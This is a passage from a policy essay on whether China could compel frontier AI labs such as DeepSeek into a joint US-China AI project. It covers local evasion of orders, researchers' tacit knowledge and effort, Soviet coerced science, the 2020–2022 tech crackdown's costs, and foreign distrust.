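Lin, a former CIA analyst, thinks local rivalry in AI is already hard for the central government to control. He writes that "thirty-plus" provincial governments are financing rival AI companies, often in tension with national priorities, in a market of 5,100 AI firms. Neither figure is much evidence about frontier labs. Mainland China has only 31 provincial-level governments, so "thirty-plus" means practically all of them. The number of firms depends on what counts as an AI company, since Wang cites a figure of roughly 80,000 that closed in the past two years alone. In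 early June, Lin also expected the national AI fund to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, but it did not.

His general point about rivalry is still plausible, but it matters less for a joint project than the figures suggest. The seven developers discussed here are headquartered in only four cities: ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu in Beijing, Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, MiniMax in Shanghai and Tencent in Shenzhen. Xi could reach agreement with four local leaders fairly quickly. He has also strengthened the party commissions above the ministries since Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote, and if he personally monitored an order, local officials would have less room to bargain than they had over a dam in the 1980s.

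Even under Xi, local governments have found ways to obey an order without giving up much. In 2016 Beijing told the provinces to close surplus steel mills, and they reported beating the target. Greenpeace and a Chinese consultancy found the next year that nearly three-quarters of the closed capacity had already been idle. Other mills had restarted, so the country's working capacity had grown. Similar evasion could be harder to detect in AI labs, because the quality of a research team is much harder to inspect than steel capacity.

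### Would they refuse?

Founders seem very unlikely to refuse openly. The state controls their licences and much of their access to chips, and they have all seen what happened to Jack Ma after he criticised regulators in public. They also depend increasingly on state money. State investors' share of DeepSeek's funding rose from 2 per cent to 27 per cent between two rounds a few months apart. Lin reports that the company had come to prefer state-backed investors that could also help it get computing power, more because chips were scarce than because it wanted to be close to the government.

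DeepSeek's fundraising also shows that a founder can bargain with the state when he has other options. Some state investors stayed out because they would not accept Liang's partnership structure, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, and those that did invest had almost no room to negotiate. This is limited evidence, because the investors were competing for a popular deal and nobody had ordered Liang to give them votes. Beijing may also have cared little about votes in a company that it can influence in many other ways. Companies have also bargained over rules. Lin notes that regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI in 2023 under industry pressure.

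Delay is much more likely than refusal, and much of it would not be deliberate, because lawyers need time to value a company, call a shareholder meeting or separate a division. Beijing needed about eight months to order and complete the return of Manus, a much smaller company. A listed lab would probably take at least as long if Beijing followed the normal procedures, and a unit of Alibaba or ByteDance perhaps longer. The leadership could skip some of these steps to save time, but this would cause more disorder in the companies.

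The more serious risk is that a company complies in form only. ByteDance could send a respectable team and a recent model to the joint project, but keep the engineers working on its next model at home as part of an app team. Officials would struggle to tell that the company had kept its best people. Beijing's campaign against price wars, which began in 2025, offers a small hint of this behaviour. It called on companies, including those in AI, to compete on quality, but DeepSeek later made a 75 per cent price cut permanent. However, that was only a general appeal, and companies would take a direct order from Xi far more seriously.

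The large groups have the strongest motive to hold something back, because their other businesses need good models whatever happens to the joint project. Liang has less reason to, because apart from his hedge fund he has no big business that would suffer if DeepSeek's best people and methods went elsewhere. If he agreed to join, he would probably bring most of what he has. This favours Goldstein and Salib's plan, under which Beijing could pick the one lab with the fewest interested parties. Forethought's limits on training would apply to every Chinese developer, so each large group and its host city would have a reason to continue some of the work under another name.

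## Why researchers' cooperation matters

Even if Liang Wenfeng signed DeepSeek over to a joint project, its researchers would still decide how much of their skill to contribute. Officials could move the files and the researchers within weeks, but they couldn't easily tell whether the researchers were trying.

### What the files leave out

The best-known argument that documents aren't enough comes from nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design. They argued that if every designer retired without training a successor, a country that started again would partly have to reinvent the bomb. The Manhattan Project's physicists had underestimated this. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent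 that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

AI labs have a similar problem. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that weights give whoever obtains them a working model, whereas techniques and know-how let them build the next ones. Some of these techniques exist only in a few researchers' minds, and some of the most valuable are simple enough to explain in a conversation. Researchers could share such an idea in minutes if they were willing, but they could also easily withhold it, because a supervisor who had never heard it wouldn't know it was missing.

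Even researchers who are willing to share what they know may fail to do so. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organisations, attributes most of the difficulty to ordinary causes, such as people being too busy to explain what they know or not knowing who could use it. But it also cites research that found "knowledge hiding", the deliberate concealment of knowledge from colleagues in the same organisation, to be widespread. The staff of a joint lab might have another reason to hide knowledge, because they might expect to compete with one another again if the project broke up.

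Software can recover some of what researchers leave out of their papers. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) describes a way to reproduce published AI research automatically by inferring the missing details from related code, test runs and common practice in the field. But the paper defines tacit knowledge as only the decisions that can be recovered from such material, so it doesn't show how much else only the researchers know.

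### Could more chips make up for it?

Know-how would matter less if a lab could replace it with computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), they found that scale alone explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, and that proprietary techniques matter considerably more away from the frontier. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* also expresses doubt that the companies have much secret sauce, because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones despite having less computing power and worse data.

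This is good evidence that one competent team could replace another. It is weaker evidence about how a reluctant team would perform, since staff at the labs in these comparisons presumably wanted their labs to succeed.

A rough calculation suggests how much extra computing power a joint lab would need to make up for poor research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a joint lab's techniques did not improve while its competitors' kept improving at that rate, it would need about 2.8 times their computing power after one year and eight times after two. Forethought's plan for training runs three or ten times larger would therefore offset about 13 or 27 months without improvement. That is an extreme case, because the lab could copy whatever its competitors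 published. Still, a joint lab with ample computing power could do mediocre research for a year or more before its models fell behind.

### Attendance and effort

Officials can check attendance, confirm that the model weights run, and count experiments. They can also set targets, but in 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why this can backfire. If an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. A researcher with a quota of experiments has less reason to take time to warn another team that its training run is about to fail.

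Trade unions have long used the work-to-rule, in which employees follow every instruction to the letter and output falls, although nobody has disobeyed. Researchers could do something similar without organising it, by answering the questions they are asked and volunteering nothing.

Beijing could appoint experts to supervise the researchers, but most people who can judge frontier research already work at frontier labs. It could also give two teams the same problem and compare the results. Forethought's plan would make this harder, because stopping frontier training elsewhere would remove the other labs officials could compare against.

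### The people behind DeepSeek

A small group may hold much of a lab's skill. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 223 authors across DeepSeek's first five papers, of whom only 31 had worked on all five. The paper on the R1 model listed 194 contributors, 18 of them as core contributors. All four of the core contributors named in an earlier paper were among the 18. Author lists are a crude measure of skill, since someone can be essential to a single paper, but they suggest that losing a few dozen people could damage a lab far out of proportion to their number.

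Most of these authors trained in China. Zegart and Johnston could trace the careers of 201 of them. Of those, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and another 49 had some American affiliation, usually for a single year. The Hoover Institution, which published that study, released an update in June 2026 that covers 356 authors of seven papers, with similar results. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. About 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

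The career data probably contains mistaken identities. It comes from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and the 2025 study lists a "Wenfeng Liang" among the researchers who had moved back and forth between China and the United States. If this is DeepSeek's founder, the listing is almost certainly wrong, since he studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and built his career in China. The same data lists other DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. The catalogue seems to have merged some people with namesakes abroad, which would mean the share with purely Chinese careers is higher than the study found. Liang said in a 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas.

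### Where researchers go

A researcher who dislikes one Chinese lab can move to another without leaving the country. Lin notes that all of China's frontier AI companies are within a two-hour flight of one another and that they poach each other's staff. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model listed ten former employees among nearly 300 contributors, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, and at least five key researchers had left for other companies since mid-2025. Guo Daya, one of the four core contributors named on both papers, was among those who left. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, cited a Chinese outlet's report that ByteDance hired him for up to 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. A vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin denied the figure the same week (Yicai Global, 2026).

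Key researchers seem to take their skill with them when they change labs. Luo Fuli, a key contributor to DeepSeek's V3, left to lead Xiaomi's AI models, which have since beaten DeepSeek's on several benchmarks, according to GMT8 Press' *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*. Xiaomi also had money and other engineers, so its progress wasn't all due to her. And DeepSeek still released V4 and raised money at a far higher valuation despite losing staff. A lab can evidently survive a few departures a year, but a forced merger might cause many at once.

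Even an ordinary reorganisation can lead a key researcher to quit. In March 2026, Alibaba's managers told Lin Junyang, the technical head of Qwen, that they planned to split his team into separate groups for different stages of training and types of data. He resigned the next day, OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다* reports, and was soon seeking money for a start-up at a valuation of about $2 billion. A merger with an American competitor would change much more than this reorganisation within one company.

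Beijing could tell other companies not to hire people who left a contributed lab, and Chinese employers would probably obey. That would keep researchers from resigning, but resignations are also the clearest warning that something is wrong. According to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*, Beijing already restricts foreign travel for some AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which could make it harder for the companies to keep them.

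Chinese researchers in the United States have mostly stayed. For the Carnegie Endowment study *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 people with first degrees from Chinese universities who were at American institutions in 2019, drawn from a random sample of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Even a few departures can matter, though, since one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

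The sample doesn't cover people who never left China, and their number seems to be growing. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that the share of its engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had fallen from about half before the pandemic to around 20 per cent. More researchers may also be returning. 이 reports in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 '귀환 가속'* that three headhunters said they had helped about 30 move from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. That count covers only the three headhunters' clients, and 30 people are a small part of the workforce.

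These studies suggest that a lab combining Chinese and American researchers would be more practical than it sounds. American labs already employ many researchers who grew up in China, so language and working habits wouldn't be the main difficulty. Loyalty might be a bigger problem, and so might location, because most researchers in either country would have to be persuaded to move.

### Staff who can object in public

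On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal control of the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to his return, and most of the directors left. The employees had money at stake too, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

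An American government that forced a lab into a joint project could face the same threat. The Cairo Review predicts that if employees revolted against defence work, policymakers would look for legal tools to get what they wanted. Those tools might apply to contracts and chips, but no American law short of conscription would let officials force an engineer to stay in her job.

The threat to resign worked at OpenAI because the staff could all move to one employer and continue their work. If member states had stopped frontier training outside the joint project, researchers could still resign, but they would have to give up frontier work or leave the member states. More of them might then stay unwillingly, and an American lab would begin to have the same problem as a Chinese one.

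American researchers might also help such a project. "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that AI company employees signed in July 2026, combines support for a slower pace with support for international coordination. Some of the people Washington would need might therefore welcome an agreement with China. But the signatories are a minority of the companies' staff, and even people who want governments to coordinate may not want to teach a competitor how to train models.

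Public resistance also helps governments. A president would learn within days that a merger was losing the staff's support, and could change the terms. Without such protests, officials in Beijing might not learn of the problem until the next model fell short of expectations.

### If AI does the research

All this assumes that labs need researchers, but they may soon need fewer. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In September it said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. These are the labs' own figures and descriptions, and the 26 per cent is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

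Independent evidence is limited and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists judge which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small expert groups, which language models can't currently access. Engineering is the part of the work that a supervisor can check most easily, so automation seems to have advanced furthest in the work where giving researchers orders was already most effective.

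Further automation of research would help a government that relies on orders. A model that does research is a file that officials can have copied. Its logs may also record why an approach failed, which a human team might never write down. But the few people who direct such models would matter more, because one researcher who chose dull problems could waste the work of thousands of AI agents. Automation therefore leaves a government with fewer people to win over, but for now the government still needs their cooperation.

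### What the Soviet Union got by force

The Soviet Union got excellent engineering out of prisoners. In the late 1930s the secret police arrested many aircraft designers and put some of them to work in prison design bureaus, known as *sharashki*. Vladimir Petlyakov's team designed the Pe-2 dive bomber at a bureau in Moscow, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of them. Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber at the same bureau. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked under Tupolev there.

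These men had strong reasons to try. The alternative was a labour camp, where Korolev had already nearly died, and success could bring release. Tupolev could ask for arrested colleagues by name, so he had an experienced team. Their results were also easy to judge, because a test pilot could measure a prototype's speed and range in a few flights.

The Soviet bomb project depended less on force, at least for its leading physicists. Prisoners mined uranium and built the sites, and Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, supervised the project. But most of the senior scientists were free men with high pay and country houses, and many believed their country needed the bomb, as the historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, complained to Stalin about Beria in 1945 and left the project. He lost his institute but could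 still do physics at home.

The scientists also had a design to copy, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed details of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. They were developing a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, but they used the American design for the first test in August 1949 because they knew it worked and feared what would happen if they failed. They tested their own in 1951. Fear made them careful, which suited a project with a proven design but would hinder a lab that has to keep finding new methods.

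People can still have new ideas under compulsion, however. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union held after the war, helped develop a much better centrifuge for enriching uranium. After his release in 1956, he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia, largely from memory.

Beijing would find it hard to recreate these conditions. It could offer release from prison only to researchers it had already locked up, and mass arrests would frighten the investors and engineers on whom China's other labs depend. A benchmark can show that a model is poor, but not whether the team could have done better. The Soviet designers were also working for their own country, during or just after a terrible war, whereas Chinese researchers in a joint project would be improving America's AI as well as China's. The Soviet cases suggest that Beijing could probably compel a team to reproduce a known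 model on familiar hardware, but they are much weaker evidence that it could compel the team to stay ahead of everyone else.

### Pay, prestige and patriotism

Chinese scientists have willingly done secret work before. Deng Jiaxian finished his doctorate at Purdue University in 1950, returned to China within days, and later led the design of the country's first nuclear weapons while his family knew almost nothing about his job. Some AI researchers would probably respond to a similar appeal to patriotism. Liang said in his 2024 interview that China's AI couldn't remain a follower forever. But patriotism is a better reason to join a national project than a joint one. Beijing would have to persuade researchers that equal standing with the Americans was itself a victory, and some might conclude that patriotism meant learning as much as possible and revealing little.

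A joint lab couldn't easily copy the pay that companies offer. The Douyin executive who denied Guo's reported salary said that ByteDance pays its AI researchers in cash and stock options that vest over four years. Options reward researchers for staying and for the company's success. A lab owned by two governments would probably have no shares to offer, so it would have to pay very large cash salaries from public funds, which both governments would be reluctant to defend.

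Prestige may matter more to senior researchers. Tencent put Yao Shunyu, whom it hired from OpenAI, in charge of both its language models and its AI infrastructure, and 이 describes this kind of authority as part of what draws researchers back. It doesn't always keep them, though. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that Pang Tianyu, another senior Tencent recruit, left after less than nine months. A joint lab could offer the best computers and colleagues in the world, but it would have only a few top jobs, and both governments would want to divide them by nationality.

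Beijing might do best to ask for volunteers from several labs and promise that they could return to their old jobs. Volunteers would probably be more candid than the staff of a company transferred whole. But Beijing would then have to recruit people one at a time, much as Washington would, and the companies themselves would stay outside the project.

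## The costs of visible coercion

If Beijing forced DeepSeek into a joint project, people with no connection to DeepSeek would draw conclusions too. A robotics founder might expect officials to want her company next, and move it to Singapore while she could. Investors might offer less for shares in other labs. Foreign governments might take the order as proof that any Chinese company does what the party tells it. These reactions wouldn't prevent the order, but they would harm Beijing's interests afterwards. The technology crackdown of 2020–2022 gives some idea of how much.

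### From one listing to several industries

In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded the e-commerce group Alibaba and its payments affiliate Ant Group, said in a speech that Chinese finance had a "pawnshop mentality" and complained that regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, the Shanghai exchange suspended the company's listing, which would have raised about $37 billion, more than any previous listing.

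Many analysts saw this as a one-off rebuke to Ma, according to Fortune's *China’s new edtech restrictions prove its regulatory crackdown has few limits* (2021). But in December the antitrust regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba, which had been pressing merchants not to sell on competing sites. In February 2021 it issued antitrust guidelines for all large internet platforms, and in April it fined Alibaba $2.75 billion, a record at the time (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

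The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration began investigating how it handled personal data, and then ordered app stores to remove its apps. Didi's shares fell by as much as 30 per cent when trading resumed after the weekend, according to EMARKETER's *Didi crackdown a sign of regulator reprisal coming to China’s Big Tech*. Fortune (2021) reported that regulators also targeted two other companies that had listed in New York that June, and that shares in Didi's big investors, including Japan's SoftBank, fell.

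Later in July the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed about 60,000 people that year, according to its founder. Before the ban, the usual view was that Beijing only wanted to rein in big technology companies and would soon stop.

Investors had therefore underestimated the crackdown at least twice in nine months. If Beijing took over DeepSeek and called the takeover a special case, it might well be sincere, but anyone who remembered Ant would have good reason to doubt the claim.

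### What the crackdown did to share prices

The largest estimates of what Beijing's technology crackdown cost are the least useful, because they include losses that had other causes. *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023), a Reuters report in Inquirer Business, found that Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com together lost about $1.1 trillion in Hong Kong market value between November 2020 and July 2023. Jeanny Yu of Bloomberg counted $2.1 trillion in losses for all the members of the Hang Seng Tech Index in the 13 months after its peak in February 2021, but she also blames slower economic growth and the fear that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies. China had repeated lockdowns and a property slump in those years too, and measuring from a peak makes any fall look larger.

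Event studies avoid most of these problems. Researchers estimate how a share would normally have moved with the market in the few days around an announcement, and attribute any difference to the news. The pandemic and the property market barely changed in those few days, so they hardly affect the result. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) uses this method and reports that news of the antitrust investigation cost Alibaba between 8.6 and 18.2 per cent of its value in Hong Kong and between 8.3 and 13.9 per cent in New York. Alibaba was worth roughly $700 billion at the time, so even the lowest estimate is about $58 billion, or about 20 times the eventual fine. Investors evidently feared much more than a fine, though some of the loss probably reflects the profits Alibaba would give up if merchants could sell elsewhere.

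It is less clear how far the fear spread to other companies. TIME's *China's Tech Crackdown Drives $200 Billion Selloff* (2020) describes two days of heavy selling across the largest technology companies, because investors thought the regulator would move on from Ma's businesses to others. But an event study from City University of Hong Kong found that competitors' shares rose while Alibaba's fell by about 15 per cent against the index. Both reactions make sense, since JD.com could hope to win merchants from Alibaba and still worry that it would be investigated next. If Beijing took only DeepSeek, Moonshot might gain customers and engineers in the same way, and its value could rise if investors believed that Beijing would stop there.

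Investors may also react more strongly to coercion in China than elsewhere. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) finds that share prices reacted more to Chinese antitrust legislation than to European or American legislation, and suggests that investors think Chinese officials have more discretion. Anthropic's record share sale fits this explanation, because investors could follow its dispute with the Pentagon through two courts. However, Anthropic is one company selling shares during an AI boom, and the Pentagon never tried to take it over.

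### Fewer investments and fewer new companies

A joint project would presumably leave most of China's start-ups alone, so the crackdown's effect on companies it didn't target matters more than Alibaba's share price. The best study of this effect is *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, Management Science, 2025), which they also explain in a blog post, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. The study compares 41 industries in which the big platforms had been heavily involved with 127 in which they had not, from 2020 to 2022. After the guidelines of February 2021, the number of investments per month fell by about 23 per cent in the first group relative to the second, and the number of new companies fell by about 17 per cent. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding.

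The comparison removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a general loss of confidence during the pandemic, but not of events that hit the platforms' industries harder. The threat of expulsion from American exchanges may be one of these, since internet companies were especially likely to list in New York. The Didi investigation and the tutoring ban also fell within the period, so the result probably measures much of the crackdown and not only the guidelines.

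Rong and colleagues think the decline came from uncertainty about what regulators would allow next. Investors didn't seem to be moving their money abroad, and new founders in the affected industries tended to avoid business models like the platforms'. But the platforms were also major investors. Alibaba and Tencent together put more than $46 billion into Chinese start-ups between 2008 and 2017, according to *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), and the guidelines restricted this kind of expansion. So some start-ups may have lost a backer even if no one else became more afraid. The same could happen in AI, where Alibaba has backed several labs.

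The study could also understate investors' fear, because comparing the two groups would not detect an increase that was equal across all 168 industries.

The much more dramatic claim that Chinese start-ups almost disappeared relies on a disputed use of data. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that founders had set up only 1,202 start-ups in 2023, compared with 51,302 in 2018. Fortune (2024) repeated the claim and added that only 260 had appeared so far in 2024, a fall of 99 per cent from the peak. The numbers came from IT Juzi, a Chinese research company whose founder, Wen Feixiang, publicly disputed how the newspaper had used them. *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* (Xu, 2024) reports Wen's explanation that IT Juzi selects which companies to include and often records new ones late. The data therefore undercount start-ups from recent years, especially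 2024, which was not yet over.

Another data company told Xu that the number of new companies rose by 48 per cent between 2018 and 2023, to about 10 million. That figure isn't a good measure of start-ups either, since a total that large must consist mostly of ordinary small businesses. The same source's count of companies that received private investment is more useful, and it fell by 36 per cent over the five years, to 12,666. The decline is serious, but it is measured from two years before the crackdown and includes the effects of everything else that went wrong in the period. The study in Management Science is a better guide to the crackdown's own effect.

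### Winning entrepreneurs back

Beijing began to reassure technology companies in 2022. That December the leadership's annual economic conference promised to support internet platforms, and in January 2023 Didi could sign up new users again. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) and Tencent 2.99 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that investors took the fines as a sign that the crackdown was over, and that Alibaba's shares in New York rose by more than 6 per cent. Investors apparently preferred a large but final penalty to continued uncertainty.

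A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment attributes the loosening of control over the private sector to weakness. China's leaders had tightened control in 2020 and 2021, when they thought Chinese AI had largely caught up and the economy was recovering fast. Then growth slowed to about 3 per cent in 2022, and ChatGPT showed that American companies were ahead, so the leaders loosened control to get the private sector's help. On this account, they might do something similar to the crackdown when they next felt strong, since they had not decided that it was wrong.

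The most visible gesture was Xi's February 2025 meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In April the legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which, according to The Wire China, promises stronger protection of business rights. The law prohibits officials from illegally seizing private companies' property or using criminal investigations to interfere in commercial disputes. It seems aimed mainly at local governments, some of which had been raising money by detaining businesspeople from other provinces.

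The law would do little to protect a lab from an order by the top leadership. It still lets the state expropriate property in the public interest if it follows the legal procedure and pays fair and reasonable compensation, and it requires private businesses to support the party's leadership. An owner could use the law to argue about the price, but probably not to keep the company.

The state was tightening its hold on DeepSeek at about the same time. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that provincial officials screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to stay away from its staff. Some employees handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. A founder who compared these reports with the new law, and watched Beijing undo the Manus sale the following year, might reasonably conclude that Beijing leaves companies alone only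 until they become important.

### Why foreign governments react

*China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) argues that the financial crisis of 2008, protests in Tibet and Xinjiang, and Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying alarmed China's leaders, who came to treat the economy as a matter of national security. They extended the party's reach into private companies. By 2018, 73 per cent of companies outside the state sector had a party cell. State funds bought small stakes in many others, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 required organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work.

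The party did this to make itself safer, but other governments felt less safe because they could no longer tell where a Chinese company ended and the state began. They responded by restricting Chinese companies, which convinced Beijing that it had to rely on itself and bind its companies more closely to the state. Political scientists call this kind of spiral a security dilemma. They usually apply the term to weapons, and Pearson and colleagues extend it to companies.

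Their evidence is mostly about timing. In November 2015 the US committee that reviews foreign investment let a group of Chinese government funds buy the chip designer ISSI for $640 million. About a year later President Obama blocked a Chinese purchase of the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, and the US Treasury pointed to the buyer's government funding. In 2010 Britain set up a centre to check the telecoms company Huawei's equipment for security flaws, so that the country could keep using it. By 2020 Britain and many other governments had decided to exclude Huawei, largely because they doubted that any Chinese company could refuse its government. The head of Australia's investment review board said in 2019 that there was "no such thing as a private company in China".

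China was also becoming much stronger in these years, and a government worried about a rising rival might have imposed the same restrictions whatever Beijing's policy towards private companies. Pearson and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with this view, but argue that it doesn't explain why companies became the main battleground. They have a stronger case against the idea that American businesses were behind the restrictions, since many of them lobbied against them. Huawei's conduct mattered too, as it had admitted in 2003 to copying some of Cisco's code. The party's control of companies was therefore probably one of several causes, but it is the one a forced merger would make worse.

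Pearson and colleagues also say that the backlash comes mainly from rich democracies and falls mainly on large companies in strategic industries. China could therefore force a lab into a project with the members of WAICO, its own AI organisation, without losing much of their trust. But a project with the United States would depend on the governments that are most suspicious, and it would involve the industry that worries them most.

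### Working with people from a forced lab

An American director of a joint lab would have to decide which Chinese colleagues could see the training code. China's Intelligence Law applies to them whether they volunteered or were forced to join, so American security officers would presumably vet all of them strictly. Forcing the Chinese lab to join might therefore make little difference to the vetting.

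Visible coercion would matter more when the Chinese staff gave a technical opinion. Suppose they reported that a new model was safe to release, and Beijing wanted it released. If their company had joined by choice and could leave, the Americans would have some reason to believe that the engineers had reached this view themselves. If officials had forced the company to join over its owners' objections, the Americans might suspect that officials had dictated the answer too. The lab would then need Americans to check every important result, and Beijing would demand the same in return, which would waste much of the talent the two countries had pooled.

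The suspicion would probably also fall on people who had done nothing wrong. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and research theft. Pearson and colleagues recount that it led to overreach and racial profiling of Chinese and Chinese American scientists, and that the department ended it in 2022 having achieved little. A similar campaign could drive away researchers in American labs who grew up in China. A joint project would need them most, since they can work easily with both sides.

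Chinese research institutes already face this distrust. The Wire China notes that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. Since both happened without any forced merger, Beijing may feel it has little goodwill left to lose, but Chinese companies could still lose customers. If Beijing showed that it could take over a lab at will, Western companies, including those with no part in the project, might stop using Alibaba's cloud or the next Kimi model.

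### Could Beijing hide the force or pay for it?

Beijing's obvious way to avoid frightening investors is to steer labs quietly. If DeepSeek announced that it was lending engineers to a state institute for an international project, outsiders might not know whether Liang had volunteered. Rong and colleagues attribute the fall in investment to expectations, and investors can't react to pressure they never hear about. Quiet steering would work less well with a listed company such as Zhipu, which would have to explain the deal to its shareholders.

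But secrecy would make foreign distrust worse. Pearson and colleagues argue that governments turned against Chinese companies largely because they couldn't tell what the party controlled. If Beijing took over the labs openly, and published the price and a list of what the state had acquired, the Americans would at least know whom they were dealing with. The better Beijing hid its role from Chinese investors, the more reason its foreign partners would have to suspect it was hiding something from them too. Beijing could tell its partners about its role in private, but it would then have to trust them to keep the secret.

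Generous compensation is more promising, at least for investors. If the state paid DeepSeek's last valuation in cash, investors in other labs might see a takeover as another way to sell their shares. Beijing would need to pay promptly and publish the formula before it chose a lab, because otherwise investors would still have to guess what they would get. Shareholders of the tutoring companies got no compensation when the government abolished their business. Money would do less to reassure founders who care about running their own company, and nothing to reassure foreign governments.

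Defenders of the ordinary assumption can also argue that Beijing has accepted such damage before and recovered, because investors overlook past crackdowns when they expect to make money. It wrecked a tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars with little apparent hesitation. A few years later, China had several of the world's best AI developers, and investors were competing to fund DeepSeek.

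Much of this is right, but the recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The crackdown didn't target AI labs, and a hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so its early success doesn't show that venture investors were no longer afraid. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was still falling in early 2025, down almost half from a year earlier, though the Carnegie Endowment attributes this partly to slow growth and geopolitics. State money has filled much of the gap. The recovery also came after Beijing had stopped the crackdown and spent more than two years reassuring people. Beijing couldn't win them back by reversing its takeover of a lab if it wanted to keep that lab in a joint project.

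The tutoring companies are also a poor comparison for AI labs, because Beijing thought the country would be better off without them, whereas it thinks China needs more AI companies. A policy that discouraged people from starting AI companies would work against that goal.

### When the cost would matter

In ordinary times, the harm from visible coercion would probably be enough to deter Beijing from seizing a lab against its founder's will. The benefits of a joint project are uncertain, the economy is weaker than in 2021, and China's leaders have quieter ways to get most of what they want. They would probably still press a founder who was already inclined to agree, especially if they paid well. OpenSeek would therefore do fairly little harm, since it involves only one Chinese lab. Forethought's limits on training would affect every founder and investor in frontier AI, and those in robotics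 or chip design would wonder whether their industries were next.

It is hard to say how much private money matters. State investors already dominate Chinese private equity, though not DeepSeek's funding, so Beijing could presumably replace frightened private investors in one or two labs. It would have much more trouble replacing people who decided not to start a company, because nobody would know who they were.

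In an emergency, Xi would almost certainly accept the fall in investment. If a Chinese model had just caused a disaster, or war over Taiwan seemed close, the leaders would have to act within days or weeks, while investment would fall over the following years. It might also fall less, because the emergency would give investors an explanation for the takeover that didn't apply to other companies. They would be less forgiving if Beijing used the emergency to take control of unrelated companies.

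In an emergency, Washington might accept a lab that Beijing had plainly seized, because it would have no time to insist on anything better. But it would still be suspicious of the lab's staff, and that suspicion would start to affect the work as soon as the two sides had to share something valuable.

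## Whether a contribution made by order would last and be believed

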